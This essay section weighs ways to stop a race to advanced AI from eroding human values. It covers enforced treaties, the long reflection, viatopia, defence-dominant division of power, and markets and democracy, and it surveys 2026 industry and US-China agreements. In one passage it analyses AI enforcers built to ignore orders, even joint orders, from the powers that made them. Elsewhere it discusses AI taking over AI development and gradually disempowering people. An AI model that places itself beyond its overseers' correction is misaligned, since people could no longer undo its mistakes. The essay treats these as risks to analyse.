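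Acting against a holdout ultimately means using force. The proposed treaty on superintelligence would create an international body to monitor AI development and ban large training runs, and its possible measures against violators range from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure. A coalition that could do this to anyone would be close to the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton. Assadi admits that the boundary between one state and many is blurred, and isn't sure which the United States was in the 1780s, under the Articles of Confederation. So the more reliably an agreement can make unwilling parties comply, the more it takes on the dangers of a world authority.

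### How machine enforcement could freeze a compromise

If rivals managed to build enforcers that neither side could subvert, their treaty would become very hard to break and also very hard to correct. Most of the world's powers could jointly set up the long-lived AGI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Its agenda could be a ban on certain weapons or a rule that people make major decisions democratically, but it could equally be reverence for one religion.

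In the example of the 60–40 split, the machine would be no use to B if A could switch it off after growing stronger, so its builders would make it ignore orders from either side alone. If the two sides can still amend the treaty together, each has a veto, and whichever side benefits from a mistake can stop the other from fixing it. B might also worry that A would one day bully it into agreeing to an amendment. The builders could prevent that by making the machine ignore joint orders too, but then nobody could undo even a mistake that both sides regretted.

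There is little reason to expect the frozen terms to be good. A gets about 60 because it had about a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, but those odds are no guide to what either side deserves or what the resources should be used for. The machine would also keep enforcing any moral mistake that both governments shared when they signed. An expiry date would let the governments reconsider, but as the date approached, both sides would start preparing for what came after it.

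Human enforcement is less reliable, but this is partly an advantage because governments that come to think a treaty is wrong can renegotiate it, stop enforcing it or leave. People choosing how to enforce an agreement have to decide how much cheating they would accept in exchange for being able to change their minds.

### Capture and collapse

Several independent powers are harder to capture than one, since a coup in one leaves the others free to resist. But they can use an agreement between them against everyone outside it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Commercial cartels exist to protect their members, and this one could easily write rules that burden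 newcomers more than members.

The collapse of an agreement would hurt its most honest members most. In the arms race described earlier, two countries had 90 each if both kept spending low and 60 each if both raced. If only one kept spending low, it had 40. A country that intends to keep its word, and has a chance q that its rival will do the same, expects 90q + 40(1 − q). If q is above 0.4, this is more than the 60 it would get from racing. If being outspent meant conquest, and so 0 instead of 40, q would have to be above two-thirds, even though the rival would have more to gain by cheating.

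Still, most of these failures return the world to the competition it already had, perhaps with one side weaker. A failed attempt to conquer the world would usually be much worse. In terms of the break-even rule, agreements are less likely to cause lock-in than a world authority, as long as people can still change them. They are probably also less likely to succeed.

### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

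The agreements that existed by late 2026 were much weaker than anything described so far, and most were meant to prevent accidents and loss of control, not value erosion. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies (over 1,300, according to IFP, an American think tank) published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Choussat and Khoja report that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It did not commit anyone to slowing down.

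Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
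3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too. The commitment lets outsiders watch a company but doesn't limit its speed, and because it is voluntary, the company can withdraw it.

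By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but the limits would bind the industry only if legislators passed them. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

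In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, a limit on everyone's speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. That is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit, whatever one thinks of the proposal.

The White House accord has more signatories and weaker terms on speed. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside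 auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and establishes no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while holding themselves to quite different standards.

The main development between governments is a dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to exchanging views and setting up the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)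 from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or penalties. A rule about human involvement would be especially hard to check from outside, because an official who approves whatever the machine recommends looks much like one who considers the recommendation first.

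The incident channel could still help with hidden information, because it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. IFP recommends also using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The harder obstacle is commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments still disagree about those restrictions. China would be accepting an agreement that kept it behind, with no assurance that the United States wouldn't use its lead to demand more later.

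## Judging a long reflection before irreversible choices

If a treaty did stop the race, its members would still have to decide what to do with the future. The philosophers behind the long reflection think people today know too little to decide this well, and that humanity should put off irreversible choices until it knows more. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes passages from two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described the idea. In one, he imagined that humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled the stars. In the other, he suggested a million years.

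In a 2019 research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Hilary Greaves and colleagues described a long reflection lasting "perhaps tens of thousands of years". The writer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years in the same year, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*. Toby Ord guessed centuries or more. He would allow longer for a decision about settling other galaxies, since the journeys would take millions of years anyway.

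Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance and expects life and progress in most areas to carry on. Before each step that could lock in much of the future, people would need to be confident about the broad shape of what they were aiming at, but they wouldn't need a final answer before they did anything. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill favours a variety of societies with fairly free migration between them, because people's choices about where to live are some evidence of which societies are better. He adds that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest.

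During a long reflection, people would have to put off settling the stars and handing moral decisions to machines. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. AIs could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people kept the final judgement or gave it up only gradually.

MacAskill hopes that by the end of the long reflection, people with very different values would have found a goal they could all support. If they hadn't, they could compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. He also considers dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade, but he worries that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

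### Why irreversible choices are different

Aristotle thought long and sincerely about ethics, and he still defended slavery because he believed that some people couldn't live well without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold equally bad views without knowing which ones. If they act on such a view and can later change course, the mistake does harm only until they correct it. An irreversible choice affects everything that comes afterwards, even if they later discover the mistake. The case for looking for such mistakes before acting is therefore strongest for the longest-lasting choices.

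Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people rely too heavily on a related argument, that preventing extinction lets wiser descendants decide what to do. Careful and open-minded people will probably avoid the worst outcomes if they end up in control, so he expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before then. Planning to think carefully later does little to prevent those cases.

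### What waiting costs

Delay puts some distant galaxies out of reach as the universe expands, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion a year.

A figure from his later work makes it possible to check this. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a light signal sent from Earth now could eventually reach places that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. A signal sent next year would fall about one light year short of that. The radius of the reachable region therefore shrinks by about one light year annually, and its volume, which depends on the cube of the radius, shrinks by three times that fraction:

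3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

This is close to Ord's rounded figure of one in five billion, which the table uses along with his estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach.

| Length of delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | fewer than one |
| 500 years | 1 in 10 million | 2,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 40,000 |
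| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 million |

A 10,000-year reflection would reduce what humanity could reach by 0.0002 per cent. If it raised the chance of choosing well from 60 to 70 per cent (invented figures), and a bad choice were worth nothing, the gain would be about 70,000 times the loss. Ord cautions that his limits on what humanity could reach assume the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which is the standard view but not settled. The loss would have to be thousands of times larger to matter much to this comparison.

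Waiting has larger downsides than delayed expansion. At Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 a century, natural disasters would have about a 1 per cent chance of ending or wrecking civilisation over 10,000 years, which is 5,000 times the loss from the delay. A civilisation would face some of this risk even if it didn't wait, but one that had spread to other stars wouldn't lose everything in a single disaster. Human-made dangers are greater still, and Ord puts the total risk for the next 100 years at one in six, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He therefore wants humanity to make itself secure before the reflection begins.

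The people living through the reflection would have to make sacrifices too. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks how anyone could expect 500 generations to give up their own interests for descendants more remote from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. If, as Ord expects, most of life carried on, they might not have to give up much, but some would still go without a technology that could have helped them.

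### Who would make everyone wait

The loss from waiting 10,000 years is only one part in 500,000 if everybody waits. But if one group stays to reflect while an equally fast rival sets out at once, the rival reaches every other galaxy first. The group that reflected might then have almost none of the universe left, even if it has learned what to do with it.

Stocker argues that the reflection would collapse if everyone knew that breaking it was selfishly rational, because everyone would then also know that it had no chance of being completed. The more likely it is that somebody will break it, the less anyone gains by waiting, and the more tempting it becomes to break it first.

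That is too strong when only a few parties can leave. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed reflection is worth 1 to each party, leaving at once is worth 0.5, and anyone who waits and gets overtaken receives nothing. A party with ten rivals, each 95 per cent likely to wait, expects 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 from waiting, so it waits. With twenty rivals it expects only 0.36, so it leaves. A few powers that trusted each other might therefore keep a reflection going, but it would become fragile once many groups could build the ships. A power-maximiser would leave however few rivals it had, because it doesn't care what the reflection might discover.

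Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from leaving. One reader of the quotations MichaelA collected similarly said that a totalitarian world government could enforce the reflection, but that presumably nobody intended one. MichaelA replied that the reflection would forbid only actions that might turn out to be major irreversible mistakes. MichaelA didn't think anyone had a detailed answer for how to stop those actions, but expected humanity to need some good answers just to survive long enough to begin the reflection.

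That reply is reasonable, but it means an authority or an agreement must first restrain competition enough to give rivals time to reflect. Reflection could then help maintain that restraint, because rivals who found a goal they all supported would have less to fight over.

Whoever provides the restraint would find it hard to stay out of the debate, because they would have to rule on which actions were too dangerous to allow and when the discussion had gone on long enough. The debate would also include whether they should keep their own powers. Stocker observes that Aristotle defended the slavery his society depended on, and suspects that the reflection's philosophers might similarly defend their own society. If reaching the reflection had meant creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, the philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that such minds don't matter.

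Stocker also objects to the order of events. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and MacAskill allows that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence. But whether to have a world government and whether to redesign human beings are the kinds of question the reflection is supposed to settle. A post on the EA Forum concludes that the future may not divide neatly into a stage for becoming safe and a later stage for deciding what to do.

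Ord partly accepts this. In notes that MichaelA reproduces, Ord says that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe. He also suggests making the commitment to safety very hard to overturn, like a constitution, but not permanent. This works for laws, but as Stocker says, people might not be able to undo a change to human nature, and those who had made it might no longer want to.

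### How much change to forbid

A reflection that forbids irreversible change needs a way to recognise it. Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that such change mostly comes from ordinary choices. Many people make small decisions that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the result is extremely hard to reverse. No one decided that cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them now would take generations. Preventing that sort of change for centuries would require far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks anything able to do it could fairly be called a "world government". He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

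In the forum discussion of his post, one reader replied that a reflection could permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The response was that if difficulty doesn't count, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible.

Values can erode entirely through reversible steps. Bostrom's uploads stop being whole minds by renting one module at a time, and any of them could cancel a rental the next day. A reflection that prohibited only voyages to other galaxies would let this go on for 10,000 years, and by then the people reflecting might have lost most of the mental capacity they need to reflect. To stop it, the prohibitions would have to cover everyday economic life, which would require something like the authority Bostrom wanted for taxing outsourcing.

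Goldstein and Salib reach a similar dilemma from economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society couldn't spend those 200 years preparing for radical change unless it blocked the growth that would cause it. The problem gets worse over longer periods, since growth of just 0.1 per cent a year would make an economy about 22,000 times larger in 10,000 years. They wonder what a reflection would add if it didn't have to block growth, because liberal societies have already spent centuries debating what is valuable.

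Judging by Ord's description, a long reflection would add a hold on a few drastic steps. That is much more modest than 10,000 years of philosophy, and a treaty might be enough to achieve it. It would protect humanity from a rash decision about the galaxies but do little about the gradual erosion of values on Earth.

Hanson also fears that a reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion could come to see it as the ideal way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could block the end indefinitely. Ord suggests making irreversible choices difficult by requiring large supermajorities, which would give such a group this veto.

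One reader pointed out that most of human history was nearly static by modern standards, so people seem able to live that way. This makes a long reflection look more feasible, but it also makes Hanson's fear more plausible. Other readers thought even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or the futures unrestrained competition might bring, and one attributed Hanson's opposition to unusual values. Hanson answered that the world of working uploads in *The Age of Em* contains a great deal that he values, probably more than today's world does. He prefers it to an eternal reflection, and isn't confident that any constraints people imposed after a shorter reflection would improve that world. In terms of the break-even rule, he and these readers disagree about E, the value of a future without the remedy, so no amount of detail about how the reflection would work could settle their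 disagreement.

### Whether reflection would find anything

A society that had stopped competing might also become worse at thinking. One critic argues that groups that misunderstand the world suffer for it in war and commerce, and that without these pressures, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or help people demand resources. Stocker similarly doubts that philosophers do their best work when isolated from the world around them. Thucydides meant his history to last for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived through a particular war.

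Stocker thinks a long reflection may have no single answer to converge on. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some good ways of life exclude each other. Athens gave its citizens broad political participation and personal freedom, while Sparta demanded military service under kings and an aristocracy, and no city could have had the virtues of both. Even if he is right, MacAskill's compromise, with different ways of life in different places, would still be possible. People could also agree to rule out the worst options without agreeing on the best, and that might justify reflecting for a few centuries, even if it didn't justify a million years.

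AI might shorten the reflection enough to avoid most of these problems. Stocker cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could repeat all human thought to date a million times per second. If the answers could be found by computation, the reflection might take days, leaving little time for anyone to defect. But competition would continue while people built the computer.

Goldstein and Salib see two ways people could then act on the machine's verdict. Society could force everyone to obey it, which would be illiberal, or the machine could argue its case in public like anybody else. They doubt that the second option would achieve much if the machine's ideals were very different from those people already hold.

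The verdict might also be wrong. Dai warns that AIs learn best from large amounts of data and quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either, so they could become better at persuading people than at being right. But he allows that philosophy might instead speed up more than science, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Relying on human judgement isn't safe either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, partly because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. On this view, people should first try to fix those flaws, which would take a long time and might fail. MacAskill, by contrast, expected the reflecting society to have great technological power already.

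### Viatopia and the one-month start

MacAskill has since made the long reflection one example of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a society that hasn't reached its final form but is well placed to get close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Lost travellers can similarly see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up. He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has gone badly in the past, and with fixing problems one at a time, which leaves open whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

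MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other negative-sum competition. A viatopia therefore already has a remedy for at least that part of the problem, but the definition doesn't explain how to get one. He also wants its structures to be hard to overturn, which would make any mistakes in them hard to correct.

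He would arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that they often adopt moral views to gain status but are reluctant to admit it. Dai thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

Goldstein and Salib object to MacAskill's more formal definition, under which a viatopia has at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best outcome. In their example, a well-meaning group could seize power. Seizing power has a lower expected value than the alternative, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching that threshold. They aren't sure which option MacAskill would recommend. Someone who uses viatopia as a guide should still compare expected values, because aiming only to reach the threshold could justify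 a coup.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with a short pause or negotiation and extending it if needed. As AI begins to improve very rapidly, the leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later several more. Alternatively, once someone has built aligned, human-level AI, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution that settles matters such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. If a month wasn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take months or thousands of years. It is the hopeful counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each short period of security to obtain a longer one.

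This removes one difficulty, since nobody has to commit 500 generations to anything. A country with a clear lead could also pause for a month on its own. But suppose its lead is six months and its nearest rival keeps working. Each month-long extension uses up a month of the lead, and after six months the two are level. The leader then can't safely continue the pause unless its rival stops too, and a rival that expects this has good reason to refuse to stop until then. Restraining competition would be a problem again at each extension, and a harder one each time.

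Extending a pause would get easier only if people spent the first months making the next extension safer. For example, inspectors could start work, and governments could agree on what would count as cheating. The best use of a one-month pause may therefore be to negotiate a second month, and to leave the debate about what is valuable until a longer pause is secure.

There would again be a danger of steering, because the country that called the convention would also have the most powerful AI, and every delegate would know that it could walk out and carry on alone. Anyone who did well under a temporary constitution would also have a reason to renew it unchanged, so repeated short extensions could make it permanent without anyone having agreed to that.

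People also disagree about when to begin. In MacAskill's version, the reflection begins once AI is advanced enough to give good advice, and one participant in a forum exchange with Dai guessed that waiting until then could make a pause ten times as useful. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and create ways to enforce a later one. It would also leave time to make AIs better at philosophy before anyone had to rely on their advice. If governments have the will for only one short pause, they should probably save it, but if the first would make a second easier, they lose by waiting. Nobody has tried such a pause, so the evidence doesn't favour either view very strongly. A one-month pause that nobody extended would at least do little damage, because the race would resume with the leader's advantage only a month shorter.

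## Judging remedies that leave power divided

A group that nobody could successfully attack could ignore its competitors, because their growth wouldn't threaten it. It wouldn't need to extend a pause or trust a treaty. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean may once have been in this position. Farmers gradually took over the arable land on the major continents, but before ocean navigation improved, they couldn't reach foragers on the most remote islands. The sea effectively gave those foragers a strong defensive advantage, and some Andamanese still live much as their ancestors did.

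The islanders didn't have to bargain with the farmers or share a government with them. A strong enough defensive advantage would likewise avoid most of the problems of treaties and world authorities, because each group could protect its own way of life without anyone else's consent.

How much protection a group needs depends on how rich its rivals are. Suppose a rival is R times as rich as the group, and must spend k times as much on an attack as the group spends on defence in order to win. To be safe even if the rival spends everything on an attack, the group must spend a share R/k of its own resources on defence. The table gives this share for some illustrative values of R and k.

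| Rival's wealth compared with the group's | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 99 times | impossible | 9.9% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 times | impossible | impossible | 1% |

When k is 1,000, a group with a rival 99 times as rich can stay safe by spending a tenth of its income on defence. But if the rival's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than the group's, defence would take almost all of the group's income after about 230 years. The group can ignore its competitors permanently only if their growth ends or attacking keeps getting harder.

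The sea stopped protecting the Andamanese when ships improved. One Andamanese people still lives apart on North Sentinel Island, which India forbids outsiders to approach. Their isolation now depends on the restraint of a much stronger power.

Space may offer a barrier that no invention could remove. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. But this would come far too late to help anyone who had already lost their galaxy or never reached one. Until then, safety would depend on weapons that nobody has built. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that it will in space, and their confidence surprises him, though he says he is no expert on the physics.

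### What a good defence can't protect

If defence takes a lot of resources, each group has to keep up with its rivals' military spending, and the arms race returns. Even if defence takes few, it favours whoever arrives first. If two groups leave neighbouring stars at close to the speed of light, one travelling 1 per cent faster, the faster group is about 100 million years ahead after 10 billion light years, and the slower group arrives to find a well-defended owner already there.

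A secure border also does not stop competition inside it. Competition among firms and digital minds could still erode whatever the group was trying to preserve, so each group would need its own remedy.

Secure borders would also protect tyrants. Bostrom listed invasion, emigration and the example of more successful societies as outside checks on bad government. Easy defence removes invasion, and a ruler who could seal the borders might remove the other two. Once the galaxies had separated, even messages could not pass between them. The result might be many small lock-ins instead of one large one.

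That would still be some improvement. If 100 groups each have a 30 per cent chance of ending up with good values (an invented figure), about 30 of them should do so. A single authority with the same chance would leave a 70 per cent risk of losing everything. The expected amount of value is the same in both cases if value is proportional to resources, so division by itself only makes the outcome more predictable. Division raises the expected value if groups that are doing badly can learn from those doing well, which requires them to stay in contact.

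### Competing now and spending later

A group with good values might avoid falling behind its rivals in settling space by competing as hard as they do until it is safe, and only then using its resources for what it cares about. Assadi traces this proposal to Carl Shulman in 2012 and says Christiano elaborated it the following year. The proposal applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space settlement.

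The handicap could be tiny. A spacecraft that can cross between galaxies and build factories must already carry an enormous amount of information, and instructions to create happy lives after the race would add very little. If they slowed the craft by one part in a trillion (an illustrative figure), it would arrive about four days late after travelling 10 billion light years. Even that delay would eventually matter in an endless race, but this race ends because, by Ord's figure, a signal from Earth can reach no further than 16.5 billion light years.

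It is harder to match a rival that burns whole galaxies for a little more speed. The group might have to burn some too, but it would have less reason to near the end of the race, when fewer places would be left to reach. Stopping late could still save a lot, because most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface. A group that wasted everything within half its sphere's radius and nothing beyond would lose only an eighth of the total.

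Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) adds a reason to expect such groups to do well. He argues that natural selection favours patience, because patient investors accumulate more wealth and people who care about politics a century from now use their influence to shape it instead of trying to win today. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that everyone earns 4 per cent a year on their holdings. Most people spend enough that their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year, while patient altruists spend less and theirs grows by 3 per cent. If the altruists start with 1 per cent of all wealth, they have half of it after about 230 years.

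Christiano explains why this hasn't happened already. Animals mostly follow drives instead of planning for distant results. People can plan, but they can't pass their values on exactly. A charitable foundation, for example, has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the population it recruits from. Machines might both plan further ahead and copy their values accurately. Christiano also thinks altruists would create most of the world's value even if they had only 1 per cent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to fill the universe with happy lives.

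But patient actors aren't necessarily good. Religious fanatics and nationalists can also care about the distant future, and a power-maximiser is more patient than any altruist because it never wants to stop accumulating. If it reinvests the full 4 per cent in the example, its wealth grows a percentage point a year faster than the altruists', so from an equal start it is about 100 times as rich after 460 years. To keep up, the altruists would have to give up even their frugal spending. They would fall behind again once they started to spend, so the plan works only if defence takes few resources by then.

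Choosing when to stop competing is also difficult. A group that stops a century too early may lose everything, which is far worse than losing a century by waiting too long. Cautious groups would therefore keep competing long after they needed to, and their values might change in the meantime. Assadi doubts that people would give up so much now for such distant benefits.

A commenter on Christiano's post questioned whether agents with stable values would survive that long. The ones people can build in time might be too inefficient to compete with messier designs, even if they could have lasted without rivals. Christiano replied that he put the probability of people managing the transition above 50 per cent but below 90.

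Assadi cites Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) for a more sceptical view of the plan. Tomasik thinks it is unclear whether Darwinian competition or the deliberate decisions of a unified government will determine the future, and that ending large-scale competition probably wouldn't end suffering. A group that became safe would be free to act on its values, which might still be unkind.

The plan also relies on the technology that makes lock-in possible, since a group's values have to survive unchanged until it can act on them. If those values are mistaken, the spacecraft will carry the mistake to every galaxy they reach. The group could instead order the spacecraft to secure each galaxy and wait for instructions. People at home could then keep reflecting without losing the race. But whoever controlled the transmitter would control everything the spacecraft had claimed, so the transmitter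 would be as tempting to capture as a world government.

### The case for markets and democracy

People who share a planet can't rely on distance to protect them from each other, so they need institutions that divide power and keep some from dominating others. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government would do this best, even in a future with advanced AI and settlements throughout space. They expect the details of these institutions to change almost beyond recognition, and imagine planets full of humans and AIs that trade with one another and belong to layers of federations, with looser rules in the layers that extend further.

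Their case for markets begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among all its members. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people couldn't write it down if asked. Someone may not know how much she values a shorter commute until she compares the rents of two flats. Prices prompt people to make such choices, and producers learn from those choices what to supply. A very capable AI could process far more records than any Soviet planner, but it would still lack the information that people reveal, or perhaps only form, when they choose. Bostrom's world authority would face the same problem, because it would have to know how much to tax outsourcing and which activities to subsidise.

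Democracy's main advantage here is that it can correct errors. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Losing parties accept defeat because they may win next time, so a country can remove a bad ruler without a war. Goldstein and Salib expect this advantage to matter more in future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and dictators may live much longer.

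Elections work best against mistakes that voters can feel. If competition has gradually made people care less about friendship, they won't vote against the government that allowed it, because their own standards will have changed. No party will campaign to restore the old ones.

Democracies can also reach compromises among people with different values. Legislatures negotiate these compromises, and individual rights protect minorities whatever the majority wants. This could become more important if enhanced humans, uploads and several kinds of AI have to live together.

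Goldstein and Salib also hope for moral progress. People can avoid uncomfortable moral arguments by retreating to the desert, but their views may die with them. To convert others, people have to listen to them, and may change their own minds. The views that spread should therefore be ones that have survived open argument. Goldstein and Salib say this depends on open exchange favouring truth over ideas that are merely good at spreading. People worried about value erosion doubt that it does, and Goldstein and Salib offer little evidence for it.

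They also argue that democratic leaders have a selfish reason to provide things that benefit everyone, because they need many supporters to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend in a country of 100 people (again, invented figures). If he needs only five supporters, he can buy their loyalty with 20 each. If he needs 51, he can give each of them only about 2, so he would do better to build a water system worth 3 to everyone. This incentive, together with elections, separated powers and individual rights, makes it harder for any institution to become dominant.

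MacAskill worries that whoever seizes resources in space first might keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib answer that early owners often lose their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners can sell a resource to people who value it more, and if they hoard it, inventors look for substitutes. The US government also broke up Standard Oil.

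The comparison with Standard Oil is weakest if galaxies are easy to defend. Standard Oil couldn't fight the courts, but the owner of a well-defended galaxy could ignore them. There is also no obvious substitute for matter and energy in general. Trade might not redistribute galaxies either. If two owners both want as many as possible, value each extra galaxy as much as the last and don't mind waiting, neither gains by selling one to the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still specialise, with one improving spacecraft while the other learns to compute more efficiently. Both would then get more from what they had, but each could still keep everything it had seized.

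### What happens when nobody needs human labour

Goldstein and Salib say that Marx predicted a crisis of capitalism because he failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond. Democratic governments built welfare states, and wages are now far higher than in his time. But workers could strike, and employers and armies needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, examines what happens when employers and armies no longer need workers and strikes lose their force.

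Once AIs can do most tasks better than people, demand for human labour might collapse. Governments could then raise their money from AI profits and would have less reason to represent citizens who produced nothing. Markets might increasingly serve AI systems as these came to control more resources and make more economic decisions. Taxes could keep people from starving but might not do much more. The economy, culture and government could all drift away from human interests without anyone seizing power, so values could erode even in societies that still held elections.

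Goldstein and Salib expect voters to prevent much of this through redistribution. If AI displaces most workers, the people demanding help will be a large majority rather than a small, poor minority. The government can give them any share of the economy's income. If they received 60 per cent, for example, businesses would still earn most of their money by giving people what they wanted, even if AIs did all the work.

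They also think *Gradual Disempowerment* misapplies the theory of rentier states, which live on income from a resource instead of taxing a productive population. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work they discuss, had in mind states such as the Gulf oil producers, where the government owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs few citizens to extract it. He wrote that domestic income, however large, is not enough to make a state a rentier state. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on citizens' taxes, and citizens could shut down production much as workers can strike today. Norway has great oil wealth under heavy state control, but its government still needs voters' consent and private companies' help, and it remains responsive.

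Goldstein and Salib think democratic politics would work even if a single company owned every AI. A leader could win by promising to tax the company heavily or to seize it and share out the proceeds, because its owners would have very few votes.

They add that people might keep their jobs for longer than *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes. Suppose, for illustration, that in an hour an AI can either produce research worth 100 or clean ten rooms, while a person can clean one room. Each room the AI cleans costs 10 in lost research, so an employer would pay a person up to 10 to clean it. If AI research became ten times as valuable, the person could earn up to 100 per room, even though the AI would still clean faster.

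Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this reverses if people and AIs need the same scarce inputs. If the land and energy that keep a person alive for each working hour could run an AI for a quarter of an hour, those inputs are worth 25, and a wage of 10 won't pay for them. If AI became ten times as productive, the wage would rise to 100, but the cost of staying alive would rise to 250. Such a person would depend on redistribution no matter how productive the economy became.

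The replies about redistribution explain why a leader who needs votes would share the wealth, but not why a leader with an army of loyal AIs would still need votes. Goldstein and Salib draw on a theory that elites accepted democracy partly because the poor might otherwise revolt. They consider whether that threat could vanish and suggest that cheap, powerful weapons might instead make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers. If so, democracy might survive, but only in a world where many people could cause a catastrophe.

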